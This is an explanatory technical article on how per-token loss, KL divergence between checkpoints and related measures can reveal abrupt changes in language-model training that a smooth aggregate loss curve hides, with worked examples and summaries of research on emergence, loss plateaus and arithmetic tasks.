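# Detecting Hidden Transitions in Neural Network Training from Per-Token Loss, KL Divergence and Related Measures

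## The loss curve, the distributions behind it, and what counts as a transition

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it outputs a probability for every possible next *token* (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary). At each training step, the network processes a batch of text, a formula scores its predictions against the tokens that actually came next, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to improve the score. Engineers monitor training with the loss curve, which plots the average score, where lower is better, against the number of steps. The curve typically drops fast, then slowly, and has few other features. Some researchers have reported that the predictions behind a smooth curve can still reorganise in short bursts, and they have looked for those bursts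 with finer measures.

### One sentence, scored token by token

The *per-token loss* is the score at a single position, calculated as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.61. The table shows the per-token losses for the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." using invented but plausible probabilities.

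| Next token | Probability given | Per-token loss |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| capital | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| France | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| . | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The seven losses average 1.99. The word "capital" contributes almost half the total, because many other words could have followed "The". "Paris", the only token that depends on a fact about the world, contributes less than one percent.

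Averaging in this way over all the tokens of a batch or a test set gives the *aggregate loss*, the number on the loss curve. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write it for sequences with $T$ predictions each as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T}\log \hat p(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\right],$$

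where $\hat p$ is the model's probability and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over texts. They also average each position $n$ separately, which gives $T$ curves where the usual plot has one. The exponential of the aggregate loss is the *perplexity*. For the sentence above it is about 7.3, so the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among seven tokens.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a shared yardstick for AI developers and published OpenAI's own figures. These cover 13 models and one fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase that was kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used them to estimate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities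 for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but one with drawbacks as the basis for a limit. All these figures compare finished models, whereas a hidden transition happens between the steps of a single run.

Researchers study a training run by saving copies of the model along the way, called *checkpoints*, and testing each one on the same text. They also repeat the run with different *seeds*. A seed fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so differences between runs that vary only in seed are due to chance. These differences can be large. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit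 numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not, so a single run from either cluster would have been misleading about the rest.

### KL divergence and the floor under the loss

Finer measures often compare whole probability distributions, where the loss uses only the probability of the token that occurred. The standard tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes,

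$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the average extra loss from predicting with $q$ instead of $p$ when outcomes follow $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

Suppose only two tokens can come next, and in real text each follows half the time, so $p=(0.5,\,0.5)$. A model gives them $q=(0.9,\,0.1)$. Then

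$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1}=-0.29+0.80=0.51.$$

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37, so a reported KL divergence is hard to interpret without knowing which distribution came first. To avoid this asymmetry, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) used symmetric measures in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, including the total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between $p$ and $q$ (0.4 here). The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences of $p$ and of $q$ from the midpoint between them (0.10 here).

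The same two-token case shows how KL divergence relates to the loss. The model's expected loss is $-0.5\log 0.9-0.5\log 0.1=1.20$. A perfect model, one that gave each token one half, would still have a loss of 0.69, because nobody can predict a fair coin. That unavoidable part is the *entropy* of the data, and the remaining 0.51 is exactly the KL divergence. The general proof takes one line, since $\log q=\log p-\log(p/q)$:

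$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)+\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Averaged over all contexts $X$ that can precede the next token $Y$, a model's expected loss equals $H(Y\mid X)$, the entropy of the next token given its context, plus the average KL divergence from the data to the model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states this identity for any model, and Cagnetta and colleagues derive it for each token position. The entropy term is the lowest expected loss a model can reach, and it drops along a passage because more context never makes the next token less predictable on average.

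Training does not change the entropy of a fixed source of text, so any fall in the expected loss is an equal fall in the average KL divergence. The loss curve is therefore the KL curve shifted up by a constant, the entropy. Nobody knows that constant for natural language, since a given context usually occurs only once, with one continuation. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) estimated it by fitting a curve to the losses of many models and finding the level where the curve would flatten out. This relationship between loss and KL divergence applies to expected loss on fresh text. On text the model has memorised, the loss can fall below the entropy. The relationship also does not hold for single tokens. For example, "Paris" had a loss of 0.11, but that number alone is not enough to work out how far the model's whole distribution at that position was from the true one.

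So measuring KL divergence as well as the loss curve provides new information only if the study compares other distributions, such as those of two checkpoints, or does not average over all tokens.

### Phase transitions, strict and loose

Researchers took the vocabulary for sudden change from physics. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the large-scale behaviour of a system with very many interacting parts, caused by a small change in some condition. That condition, such as temperature, is called the *control parameter*. An *order parameter* is a single quantity whose value identifies the system's phase. Arnold and colleagues give the example of water's density, which drops suddenly at the boiling point and so is enough to distinguish liquid from gas. Finding an order parameter for an unfamiliar system takes intuition and prior knowledge, so they wanted an automatic method.

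Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, summarise the two textbook kinds of phase transition. In a *first-order* transition the order parameter jumps, and the two phases can coexist, as water and steam do in a kettle. In a *continuous* transition the order parameter grows from zero without a jump, as the magnetisation of iron does on cooling, and fluctuations become very large near the critical point. Strictly speaking, both kinds are sharp only in the limit of infinitely many parts. In any finite system the curves may be steep but are still smooth, so physicists establish a transition by showing that the curves steepen with system size as theory predicts.

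Hardly anyone applies that test to a training run. Arnold and colleagues explicitly use a wider definition, a sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour as a control parameter varies, and almost anything can be the control parameter. In one experiment, they replaced T in the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" with an integer and raised it step by step. The output distribution of one instruction-tuned model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, changed sharply around 42, as it should if the model can compare numbers. In another, they prompted the public Pythia models with a bare integer and found a sharp change between 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is that the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 upwards as two, so a model's output can change suddenly without any change in what it has learned.

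When the control parameter is the training step, "phase transition" usually has this wider sense. The exceptions are mainly in theoretical work on *grokking*, in which a network begins to succeed on held-out examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Hong and Hong themselves cite a review that treats the term as a metaphor in deep learning, because training is far from thermal equilibrium. The word *transition* alone is better kept for the modest claim that some measured quantity changes mostly within a short stretch of training. A transition is *hidden* if the aggregate loss shows no visible kink or drop at the same time.

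How abrupt a change looks depends on the scale of the step axis. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 1,000,000, the second half of training takes up about five percent of the width, so a slow improvement over those 500,000 steps looks abrupt. Hong and Hong plot training steps on a linear axis for this reason.

### How a scoring rule can manufacture a jump

The choice of metric, like the choice of axis, can produce an abrupt change that is not in the model. From 2022 onwards, several papers described *emergent abilities*, where small language models fail at a task almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeed. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the metric.

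Their model assumes that the per-token loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters grows, so the probability of getting one token right, $q=e^{-\text{loss}}$, rises smoothly too. An answer counts as correct only if all of its tokens are correct. If errors are independent, a ten-token answer is correct with probability $q^{10}$.

| Per-token accuracy $q$ | Loss, $-\log q$ | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact match, $q^{10}$ |
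|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.028 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.107 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.349 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.599 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.904 |

Between $q=0.5$ and $q=0.7$ the model gets much better, but the exact-match score stays close to zero. On a test of 100 questions, a model with $q=0.6$ would most likely get none right and look incapable. Between $q=0.8$ and $q=0.99$ the score rises steeply. Over the whole range, the number of wrong tokens falls linearly as $q$ rises.

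Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As the models grew, ability appeared suddenly when answers were scored by exact match, but improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by how many tokens needed changing. A larger test set showed that even the small models performed above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large set of tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and an all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. They also deliberately produced a jump in an image network's measured ability by counting a reconstruction as a success only when its error fell below a cutoff.

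The independence assumption is false, as they say in a footnote. They also say that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their claim covers only some earlier reports of them. They compare models of different sizes and don't track any model through training. But the arithmetic of $q^{10}$ is the same when $q$ rises with training steps, so a sudden rise in accuracy at step 20,000 is weak evidence that the model changed suddenly at that step.

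Some jumps remain even with continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, a squared error on the predicted probabilities. Performance stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then improved. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that the statistic used to count jumps on BIG-Bench can miss them. For example, four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get an emergence score of only 8.5, which is below the threshold.

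The variation across random seeds is the result hardest to explain under the mirage argument. Zhao and colleagues scored their addition models by the highest per-token loss anywhere in the answer, which is a continuous measure, and the runs still split into two clusters. They also made 80 copies of a small pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset the last attention layer and output layer of each to different random values, and trained the copies further on a mixture containing ten percent MMLU questions. The losses again split into two clusters, far more clearly than would be expected by chance. These 80 copies are not fully independent runs because they share most of their weights, but the addition models are independent. On this account, the gap between failing and succeeding runs is real, and the probability that a run succeeds changes gradually with model size.

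The practical lesson for anyone studying training was to measure something continuous. Hong and Hong cite the critique as their reason for tracking KL divergence, vocabulary counts and the dispersion of word counts in generated text. The lesson is harder to follow than it looks, because a count of correctly spelled words is itself an exact-match score over letters.

### Three things called "internal"

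Hong and Hong call their measures "internal" in one place and "external" in another. This confusion is common, and it matters because "internal" can refer to three different things.

Some measures, including per-token losses and KL divergences between checkpoints, are computed from next-token probabilities. A researcher needs access to these probabilities but does not need to generate text, so the same checkpoint and passage give the same numbers every time.

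Statistics of generated text, such as average word length or the share of real words, depend both on the network's probabilities and on how the researcher draws tokens from them. Researchers usually control the drawing with a temperature $\tau$, which makes the probabilities proportional to $e^{z_i/\tau}$, where $z_i$ are the network's raw scores. Near zero, the model almost always outputs its top choice, and at high temperatures it outputs nearly random tokens. Arnold and colleagues varied only the temperature of the smallest Pythia model, keeping its weights fixed, and found two sharp changes in its text, at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. A jump in text statistics during training could likewise come from a small shift in probabilities that the sampling rule amplifies.

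The weights and the *activations* (the intermediate values that the network computes on a given input) are internal to the network. Measuring them carries the opposite risk of detecting a change that doesn't affect the model's behavior. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections can move the weights a long way without changing any prediction.

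## Why a smooth or flat average can hide change

Averaging the loss over tokens can hide change in two ways. The losses of individual tokens can drop suddenly but at different times, so the average falls smoothly, or the loss can rise on some tokens and fall on others, so the average stays flat. Some flat stretches occur instead because the gradient of the loss almost vanishes, which slows training itself.

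### Staggered drops

Take a test set of 10,000 tokens. Each token's loss sits at a high level, falls by 3 nats within 100 steps and then stays put. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. A fall of 3 nats multiplies the token's probability by about 20, for example from 0.04 to 0.8.) Now spread the dates of the drops evenly over 10,000 training steps, so that one new drop begins at each step. At almost any moment 100 tokens are falling by 0.03 nats per step and the other 9,900 are still. The average falls by

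$$\frac{100\times 0.03}{10{,}000}=0.0003\ \text{nats per step},$$

or 0.03 nats every 100 steps. Every token has changed abruptly, yet the loss curve is a straight line. The same line would result if all 10,000 tokens improved slowly together.

A jump appears in the average only if enough tokens drop at about the same time. Suppose 2 percent of the 10,000 tokens drop by 3 nats each within the same 100 steps, while the drops of the rest remain staggered. Those 200 tokens lower the average by $200\times 3/10{,}000=0.06$ nats, and the others lower it by about 0.03 nats over the same steps. The average therefore falls about three times as fast as usual for one percent of the run.

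| Share of tokens dropping together | Extra fall in the average (nats) | Background fall over the same 100 steps (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.030 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 2% | 0.060 | 0.029 |
| 10% | 0.300 | 0.027 |

Whether anyone would notice a step of 0.06 nats depends on the noise. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 in validation loss across five seeds of a 50-million-parameter model. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds differences on the order of 0.01 between the smoothed training losses of repeated runs of a 124-million-parameter model. A step of 0.06 is well above both, although these figures compare separate runs, and the noise within one run could be larger or smaller. The step is harder to see on a plot. A model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens starts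 at a loss of 10.8, and the step would take up less than one percent of the height of an axis running from 10.8 to 3. A group making up 0.1 percent of the tokens would move the average by about as much as a change of seed does.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, put the argument in general form. They model each token's loss as a sigmoid, a smooth step from a high plateau to a low one, and define the token's *learning time* $\tau$ as the centre of the step. If all the steps have roughly the same shape, the downward slope of the average loss at training step $a$ is

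$$-\frac{dL}{da}\approx\int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the density of learning times and $g$ is the slope of one typical drop. An even $p$ gives the straight line above, and a spike in $p$ gives a steep stretch. If $p$ thins out gradually, the result is a curve that falls fast and then slowly, like most real loss curves, and Wang and colleagues did measure a long-tailed $p$ in pretraining runs. The integral also blurs: no detail in $p$ much narrower than a single drop survives in the average.

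*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that a smooth total error can hide abrupt learning in a two-layer network trained to imitate a target network with many neurons of unequal weight. The network learns each target neuron abruptly, but the neurons take different lengths of time to learn, so the total error follows a smooth power law.

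None of this licenses the reverse inference, from a smooth curve to hidden jumps. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) lists several mechanisms whose power-law curves have the same shape, and one of them involves no jumps at all. Suppose every component of the error decays exponentially, each at its own rate $r$, and the rates follow a gamma distribution with shape $k$ and scale $s$. The average is then

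$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-rt}\right]=(1+st)^{-k},$$

which is a power law at late times, built entirely from gradual improvements. Only the individual curves can settle which mechanism is at work.

Psychologists ran into the same problem with human learners. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) cite the psychologist Estes's warning that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same average curve. They simulated 50 people who each jumped from chance to near-perfect accuracy in a single block of trials. Because the jumps came at different times, the group average climbed gradually. The jump reappeared in the average when they aligned the records at the block where each learner first reached a sustained 83 percent correct.

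Lining up learning curves at the criterion can exaggerate the change, as Smith and Ell describe. If the block just before the criterion had been a lucky one, it would have counted as part of the successful run. The blocks before the criterion therefore look worse than the learner's true ability, and the blocks after it look better. In their simulations, the distortion was negligible for changes as large as those of their human subjects, who went from about 55 to 96 percent. With token losses, the risk is greater when the drop is small. Even pure noise will show a fall on average if many series are aligned on the largest fall in each. Checking that a token's loss drops at the same step in an independent run guards against this.

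### Gains and losses that cancel

Staggered drops in loss still lower the average, but the average doesn't change if loss falls by one nat on half the tokens and rises by one nat on the other half.

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured this kind of cancelling while pretraining models of 14 million to 472 million parameters. For each token $i$ they took the change in loss, $\Delta\ell_i$, between a step and twice that step. They then computed the average size of the changes, $M$, ignoring their signs, and the fraction $D$ that cancels:

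$$M=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i|\Delta\ell_i|,\qquad D=1-\frac{\left|\sum_i\Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i|\Delta\ell_i|},\qquad |\Delta L|=M(1-D).$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $\Delta L$ is the change in the aggregate loss. Early in training, the fall in loss slows abruptly. Over that slowdown, $M$ fell only from 0.75 to 0.5, while $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, so the change in the aggregate loss shrank from $0.75\times0.5=0.375$ to $0.5\times0.05=0.025$ nats. Judging by the loss curve alone, learning had slowed fifteenfold, but the typical token's loss was still changing by half a nat. Some of that change is back-and-forth fluctuation with no lasting effect, since Mircea and colleagues found less cancellation when they compared steps further apart.

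Cancellation can occur in text because the same token can have different continuations. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023) gives the example of a colon followed either by "the" or by a new line. Until a model can tell the two situations apart, raising the probability of one continuation takes some probability from the other.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for opposing groups inside the loss of single tokens. A token may depend on several skills, so its own loss curve can average over several events. Their method, POLCA, splits the change in a token's loss between two checkpoints according to the directions in which the weights moved. To first order, the part belonging to a direction $b$ is

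$$\langle b,\nabla_\theta \ell_i\rangle\,\langle b,\Delta\theta\rangle,$$

the slope of the loss along $b$ times the distance travelled along $b$, to which they add a correction for curvature. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, they found two clusters of tokens whose losses mirrored each other along one direction. One cluster contained noun phrases in apposition ("Paris, the capital") and the other contained similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. The falls were generally larger than the matching rises. These movements belong to components of the loss, and the components depend on the chosen directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues used directions of high curvature and regard the best choice as an open question.

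### What each measure can detect

Suppose a test set has two tokens with losses (2, 2), and after more training the losses are (1, 3). The average is still 2, but the standard deviation has risen from 0 to 1, so a histogram of token losses would show the change.

If the losses on two tokens go from (1, 3) to (3, 1) nats, the average, the standard deviation and the whole histogram stay the same. Comparing each token's loss before and after shows that both changed by 2 nats.

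Even that comparison can miss something. Suppose that at one position the model gives three candidate tokens the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and later (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The first candidate is the one that actually comes next, so the loss is 0.69 both times. The KL divergence from the earlier distribution to the later one is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.5}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.1}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.4}=0.3\log 4=0.416\ \text{nats}.$$

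More data would not necessarily reveal the swap. If the second and third candidates are equally common in real text, the two models have the same expected loss over any number of occurrences, because their predictions differ from the true distribution by the same amount, in different directions.

| Change between two checkpoints | Average loss | Spread of losses | Each token's loss | KL divergence between checkpoints |
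|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses (2, 2) to (1, 3) | same | differs | differs | above zero |
| Losses (1, 3) to (3, 1) | same | same | differs | above zero |
| Probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), first token correct | same | same | same | 0.416 nats |
| Hidden features only | same | same | same | zero on the measured inputs |

KL divergence is never negative, so changes at different positions cannot cancel, but averaging can still dilute them. If one token in a thousand changes by 2 nats of KL divergence and the others don't change, the average over all tokens is 0.002 nats. In the example with 10,000 staggered drops, the average divergence between checkpoints 100 steps apart would be about as constant as the slope of the loss. Detecting staggered changes therefore requires looking at tokens separately or in groups, even with KL divergence.

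Rescaling the weights, like swapping hidden units, can produce the last row of the table. Take a network that multiplies its input by 2 and the result by 3. Change the two weights to 6 and 1, and the hidden value in the middle triples while the output stays at six times the input. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study the general case of two weight matrices applied in turn. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing

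$$W_1\to QW_1,\qquad W_2\to W_2Q^{-1}$$

leaves the product $W_2W_1$ unchanged, so the hidden features can drift continuously with no effect on any output. For one task they chose weights that arranged the hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task perfectly. Networks that must tolerate noise in their weights have much less of this freedom.

However, a study that measures only hidden features can miss a change in behaviour. Braun and colleagues point out that the function can also change while the hidden representation stays fixed, for example if only $W_2$ changes. Features may also shift in a way that hardly affects the training loss but greatly affects how the network handles new inputs. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) proves that this is possible for networks learning modular addition.

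### The divergence between nearby checkpoints

The sensitivity of KL divergence has a cost: it is above zero whenever the output distribution moves at all, and its size depends on how far the weights have travelled. *A Common Framework for Natural Gradient and Taylor based Optimisation* (2018) contains the standard derivation. Let $p_\theta$ be the model's distribution with weights $\theta$, and let a short stretch of training change the weights by $\delta$. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives

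$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\|p_{\theta+\delta})\approx-\delta^\top\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log p_\theta\right]-\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla^2\log p_\theta\right]\delta,$$

with the expectations taken under $p_\theta$ itself. The first term is zero, because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log p_\theta\right]=\sum_x p_\theta(x)\frac{\nabla p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)}=\nabla\sum_x p_\theta(x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

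What remains is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\|p_{\theta+\delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log p_\theta\,\nabla\log p_\theta^\top\right].$$

The matrix $F$ is the *Fisher information*. It measures how strongly the output distribution responds to each small change in the weights.

For example, suppose a model has one weight $z$ and two possible tokens, and the probability of one token is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z=0$ the Fisher information is 0.25. Moving $z$ from 0 to 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.00125, and moving it from 0 to 0.2 gives 0.0050, which is four times as much even though nothing about the model reorganised between the two cases.

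Arnold and colleagues derive the same limit for a wider family of distances, and smooth members of the family such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence follow the quadratic rule too. (The total variation distance grows in proportion to the step instead.)

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, so doubling it roughly quadruples the KL divergence between successive checkpoints if the direction of the weight change and $F$ stay the same. Training runs commonly raise the learning rate at the start and lower it later, and this schedule alone can produce a peak in KL divergence.

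Uneven checkpoint spacing can also produce a jump in a plot of divergences between successive checkpoints. The Pythia checkpoints come at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every multiple of 1,000. The interval from 512 to 1,000 is 488 steps long, and the next is 1,000 steps long. If the weights moved steadily in a straight line, the divergence would rise by a factor of $(1000/488)^2\approx4.2$ from one interval to the next because of the spacing alone.

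Training does not move the weights in a straight line for long. If they follow a random walk, their squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps, and within the quadratic approximation so does the KL divergence. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia models between steps 120,000 and 130,000. The squared distance between weights grew roughly in proportion to the spacing between checkpoints, but the KL divergence grew only as the spacing to a power of about 0.2, so doubling the spacing raised it by about 15 percent. Kishino and colleagues suggest that many different weight settings give nearly the same output distribution, so the weights keep drifting while the model's behaviour stays within a narrow range. Their checkpoints were at least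 1,000 steps apart, so the quadratic approximation may still hold at shorter distances.

Dividing a divergence by the number of steps or its square is therefore not a reliable correction. It is safer to use equally spaced checkpoints, plot the learning rate alongside the divergence, and repeat the calculation at a second spacing to see whether the peak stays at the same step. Arnold and colleagues also average the output distributions of $L$ neighbouring checkpoints on each side of a candidate step and compare the two averages. A larger $L$ moves the measure further from the Fisher limit and makes it less sensitive to a single unusual checkpoint.

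Estimating $F$ from training gradients introduces another error, because $F$ averages over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, while training gradients use the tokens in the data. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) shows that the two versions of $F$ agree if the model's distribution matches the data, but early in training it does not.

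### Plateaus where the gradient vanishes

In small experiments, the loss often stays flat for a long time and then falls steeply. Staggering does not explain the plateau, because it would keep the average falling. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) offers an explanation based on the loss function.

The training sequences come from *n-gram* models, in which the next token depends only on the previous $n-1$ tokens. Each sequence has its own random table of next-token probabilities, so the network must infer the table from the sequence itself. A simple solution counts how often each token has occurred so far (a unigram estimate). A better one counts which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the latest token (a bigram estimate), and a trigram estimate does the same for the latest two tokens. In training on 4-gram data, the test loss plateaued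 at levels matching the losses of these shorter-context estimates.

The reason lies in the gradient. For any weight $\theta_i$,

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_i}=\mathbb{E}\left\langle p_\theta(x)-p(\cdot\mid x),\ \frac{\partial\log p_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right\rangle,$$

where $x$ is the context. The gradient is thus the prediction error multiplied by the sensitivity of the prediction to that weight, averaged over contexts.

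Suppose the latest token is A. The next token is X with probability 0.9 if the token before A was B, and 0.1 if it was C. Both cases are equally common. A model that ignores the earlier token does best by giving X a probability of 0.5, which is 0.4 too low in the B case and 0.4 too high in the C case. If a small change to the model's parameters would also shift its prediction equally in both cases, the two errors cancel exactly in the average gradient. The gradient is then zero, even though a model that used both tokens could reduce the loss from 0.69 to 0.33 nats.

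The condition on sensitivity is the hard part of the proof, because the network also contains weights that could fetch the earlier token. Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, fetch information from earlier positions with components called attention heads. In the solutions that Varre and colleagues construct, the heads that would fetch the unused tokens output zero, and changing their weights slightly has almost no effect on the prediction. These solutions are called *near-stationary points* because the gradient vanishes only as the sequences become infinitely long and the weights infinitely large. The theorem covers a simplified two-layer transformer. It describes the loss landscape but doesn't establish whether training will come near such a point or how long it will stay.

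Varre and colleagues checked this sequence in an experiment on trigram data with five possible tokens, using two first-layer heads. At first, both heads attended evenly to all previous tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the most recent one, giving a bigram estimate. Then one head shifted to the token before that, and the loss fell to the trigram level.

The time spent near such a point follows from a short calculation, if the point is a saddle, meaning that the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Let $u$ be the distance travelled in the downward direction, starting from a tiny value $\varepsilon$. Near the saddle it grows exponentially, $u=\varepsilon e^{\mu t}$, and reaches 1 at

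$$t=\frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

*Focus and Dilution* (2026) derives this logarithmic dependence for attention. With $\mu=0.01$ per step and $\varepsilon=0.001$, escape takes about 690 steps. The improvement in loss grows as $u^2$, so halfway through those steps it is only a thousandth of its final size, and three quarters of it comes in the last tenth. The loss therefore seems to change suddenly, although the weights have been moving away at a steady exponential rate throughout. Escape can also depend on factors this calculation leaves out. In the grokking experiments of *Feature Lottery?* (2026), the length of the plateau varied more than tenfold with the strength of weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero. Without weight decay, none of three runs escaped.

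Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, used KL divergence to track a model's movement from one solution to the next. In their task, the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions with unequal influence. They compared the model with reference predictors that use only the most influential group, the top two, or all three. The divergence from each incomplete predictor fell as the model approached it and then rose as the model moved on, while the divergence from the complete predictor fell and stayed low. This method is more specific than measuring the distance between successive checkpoints because it identifies which predictor the model currently resembles, but it requires knowing the intermediate solutions in advance.

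How distinct the stages look depends on the data. When each group of positions had 1.5 times the influence of the next, Yüksel and colleagues saw three clear stages. At a ratio of 1.3, the stages overlapped and the bumps in the loss were fainter. When all groups had equal influence, the model learned one group first, then the other two together.

A model can also change measurably while its loss is nearly flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list, modulo 17. The model soon learned the first answer, which only copies the first input, but still got the rest wrong. Over the first 50 steps, its outputs became highly repetitive and the hidden representations at different positions became almost parallel. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but attention moved steadily towards the correct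 positions and the outputs became less repetitive. The eventual drop in loss was visible, so it was not a hidden transition, but the flat loss hid the progress leading up to it.

Gopalani and Hu then tested whether the attention pattern was holding the model back. Multiplying attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, and multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. The plateau disappeared when they started a new run with the attention and embedding weights of a trained model. It remained when they used the trained weights of the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately.

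## Experiments on arithmetic tasks where the learned solution is known

When researchers know the solution a network learns for a task, they can measure how much of it the network has built at any point in training, regardless of the loss. Most of these experiments train small networks on tasks with exact rules, such as arithmetic on a finite set of numbers.

### Sparse parity

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) studied a task called sparse parity. Each input is a string of $n$ random values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of the values at $k$ fixed positions, which the network has to find. If $k=3$, knowing two of the three values doesn't help predict the label, because the third is equally likely to make it $+1$ or $-1$. A partial solution therefore barely lowers the loss, which stays near chance level for a long time before it drops.

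The paper argues that the gradient steers training towards the relevant positions from the start, so training does not have to find them by random search. For a hidden unit that switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, the gradient for weight $w_i$ depends on the average of $y\,x_i$ over the inputs that switch it on, where the label $y$ is the product of the $k$ relevant inputs. If position $i$ is relevant, $x_i$ already appears in $y$, and since $x_i^2=1$ the product shrinks to $k-1$ values. If position $i$ is irrelevant, the product grows to $k+1$ values. A unit that responds to the majority of its inputs correlates more strongly with short products than with long ones. With $k=2$, $n=51$ and equal starting weights, the gradient is 49 times larger on the relevant weights. This difference is called the *Fourier gap* because products of inputs are the equivalent of waves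 for functions on strings of $\pm1$.

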